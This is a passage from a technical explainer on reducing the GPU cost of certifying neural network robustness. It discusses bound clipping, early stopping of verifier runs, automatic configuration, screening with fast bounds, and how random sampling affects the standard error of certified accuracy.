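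| lsnc | 142 million, 115 s | 92 million, 99 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.7 million, 1,194 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

The times without clipping seem to come from VNN-COMP 2024 and so perhaps from a different machine, but the two clipping columns can be compared with each other. On nn4sys, complete clipping visited a fifth fewer subproblems than relaxed clipping but took more than twice as long. Complete clipping was faster on a much harder problem, proving that a controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable. The verifier took 22 hours with complete clipping and 58 hours with relaxed clipping, and it failed to finish within three days without clipping.

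### Stopping hopeless runs

A verifier could also monitor its search and stop when a timeout looks likely, for example because the number of open subproblems keeps growing. Kaulen, König and Hoos proposed this in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification* (2025), and the OVAL verifier used a similar rule in the original MTL-IBP experiments.

The logarithmic curve fitted earlier gives a rough idea of how much compute could be saved. On that curve, an average MTL-IBP network has 628 images still undecided after 100 seconds, and 276 of them get a verdict by 1,000 seconds. A hypothetical predictor could check every undecided run at 100 seconds and stop 90% of the 352 that would not finish by 1,000 seconds, while wrongly stopping 10% of the 276 that would.

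| Rule | GPU hours per network | Verdicts lost |
|---|---|---|
| every run may use 1,000 s | 131 | 0 |
| every run stops at 100 s | 21 | 276 |
| invented predictor at 100 s | 50 | 28 |
| perfect predictor from the start | 33 | 0 |

The hypothetical predictor saves more than 60% of the time and lowers certified accuracy by at most 0.3 points, while the fixed short limit lowers it by up to 2.8. A real predictor may do worse, especially on networks unlike those used to build it. If it stops runs too early on one kind of network, it also biases the comparison between training methods, whereas a fixed limit at least applies the same rule to all of them.

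### Tuning the verifier

α,β-CROWN has many settings, including the branching rule, the number of gradient steps per bound and whether to use cuts. BICCOS shows how much they can matter. On a set of 30 OVAL problems, the basic version proved 22 and the automatic mode proved 26, although the average time per proof rose from 19 to 60 seconds. On an MNIST network the automatic mode certified two images fewer than the basic version.

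A program can search for good verifier settings instead of a person choosing them by hand. Kaulen and Hoos did this in *Automated Algorithm Configuration of α,β-CROWN* (2026), as Kaulen and colleagues note. The search also uses GPU time. If it took 200 hours and cut certification time by 20%, the time saved would make up for the search after about eight networks that normally take 131 hours each. Someone certifying a single network would use less GPU time with the standard settings.

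König, Hoos and van Rijn (2022) applied automatic configuration to MILP solvers and built portfolios, which are sets of configurations that do well on different problems. Suppose one configuration takes 10 seconds on image A and 1,000 on image B, while another takes the reverse. Either one alone takes 1,010 seconds for both images. Running the two side by side and stopping when the first finishes takes 20 seconds of computing time per image, or 40 in total. The gain disappears if the same images are hard for both configurations, and an image that times out under both takes twice the computing time it would with one.

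### Choosing networks with fast bounds

The largest saving comes from running branch-and-bound on only a few candidate networks. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues used fast bounds to narrow 300 networks to ten, then ran the complete verifier on those ten, which took 1,311 hours. At the same average, all 300 would have taken about 39,000 hours, or four and a half years on one H100.

The rank correlations mentioned earlier measure how well this stand-in works among the finalists. Spearman's formula for them is

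ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of dᵢ²) ÷ (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of networks and dᵢ is the number of places network i moves between the two rankings. The table gives ρ, with n in brackets.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.74 (11) | 1.00 (13) | 0.62 (9) |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.85 (10) | 1.00 (8) | 0.70 (5) |
| SABR | 0.67 (11) | 0.84 (12) | 0.39 (7) |
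| MTL-IBP | 0.33 (10) | 0.98 (12) | 1.00 (2) |

The average ρ of 0.76 includes a perfect score for two MTL-IBP networks on Tiny ImageNet, which is almost uninformative because ρ can only be 1 or −1 for two networks. A value of 0.33 for ten networks means a typical network moved about three places. For seven networks, ρ must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, and SABR's is only 0.39.

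Fast bounds rank two networks in the wrong order when the complete verifier's search adds enough certified accuracy to the lower-ranked network to put it ahead. Fast bounds are therefore least reliable as a substitute for the full search on SABR and MTL-IBP networks at small perturbation radii, where the search adds the most.

The correlations probably understate how well fast bounds work across all 300 candidates, because the finalists are similar and poor networks are easy to spot. But the complete verifier never ran on the rejected networks, so nobody knows whether one of them would have beaten the finalists. Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge this gap but note that the search still found networks better than the published ones. A cautious researcher could give the doubtful candidates a short branch-and-bound run on a sample of images.

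### Certifying a random sample

Suppose a verifier would certify a share p of all images, and we run it on n images drawn at random. Count each image as 1 if certified and 0 if not. The average of this count is p, and its variance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The variance of a mean of n independent draws is n times smaller, so the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

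At a certified accuracy of p = 0.64, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points for 1,000 images and 3.4 for 200. About 95% of samples give an estimate within two standard errors of the true value, so a result from 200 images could be six points off. Halving the standard error takes four times as many images.

If the aim is to estimate the result for a particular test set of N images, drawing the sample without repeats further reduces the standard error, multiplying it by √((N − n)/(N − 1)). Even so, reducing the standard error to half a point at p = 0.64 takes about 4,800 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. A plain random sample can therefore be used to detect a ten-point difference between training methods with little compute, but not the differences of less than a point that many papers report.

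Sampling only from the images that need the search is much more efficient than sampling from the whole test set. For the MTL-IBP network of Mao and colleagues at 2/255, CROWN-IBP certified 2,331 images. Another 4,438 withstood the attacks but were not certified by CROWN-IBP, and MN-BaB proved 4,110 of these, or 93%. If we ran CROWN-IBP and the attacks on the whole test set, but MN-BaB on a random 1,000 of the 4,438, the standard error of the certified accuracy would be 0.3 percentage points. It would be 0.9 points for a random sample of the whole test set that needed the same number of searches.

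Papers often use the first n test images instead, as *Certified Training* did with 1,000. The formula doesn't strictly apply to these images because they weren't drawn at random, though they may behave like a random sample if the file was well shuffled. If every paper tests on the same 1,000 images, they also all share the same sampling error, and researchers may gradually tune their methods to those images. Drawing the sample with a published random seed would be just as reproducible, and using a new seed for each study would keep studies from sharing the same error.

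Comparing two verifiers on the same images cancels much of the sampling error. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark of 200 images, BICCOS with clipping certified 131 and β-CROWN 119, a lead of six percentage points. The standard error of that lead would be 4.8 points if the samples were independent, but it is only 1.7 if BICCOS with clipping proved everything β-CROWN did plus 12 more. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* gives no error bars, on the grounds that verification is deterministic. That is reasonable for a claim about those particular images, but a claim about other images from the same source still carries sampling error.

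### The dispute over long limits

Kaulen and colleagues favor verification that uses little compute over ever longer time limits, partly because only groups with large computing clusters can take part if a fair comparison takes thousands of GPU hours. They also rely on their finding that short limits preserve the fronts, though they caution that their results may not hold for new methods or datasets.

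The argument for long time limits is that they measure robustness more closely. On CNN-B-Adv, β-CROWN certified 47.5% of images with a 200-second limit in the BICCOS experiments, and BICCOS later certified 54.5% with the same limit. The network was the same, so β-CROWN had missed at least seven percentage points of its robustness. Rewarding only fast verification would favour networks that suit today's verifiers, and might lead researchers to discard others that a better verifier could soon certify. It could also encourage researchers to rely more on interval bounds in training, which tends to lower natural accuracy.

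Kaulen and colleagues have the stronger case for comparing training methods, where hundreds of networks must be verified and most of the useful differences appear early. The long limit is worthwhile for measuring how robust one particular network is, and sampling reduces the GPU time it requires. On the logarithmic curve, running an average MTL-IBP network for 100 seconds per image takes 21 hours and leaves 628 images unresolved. Continuing a random 100 of them to 1,000 seconds would take about 18 more hours, for a total of 39 hours, compared with 131 if all 628 were continued. The estimated certified accuracy at 1,000 seconds would have a standard error of about 0.3 points, and the images proven in the first 100 seconds would still give a guaranteed minimum for the test set.
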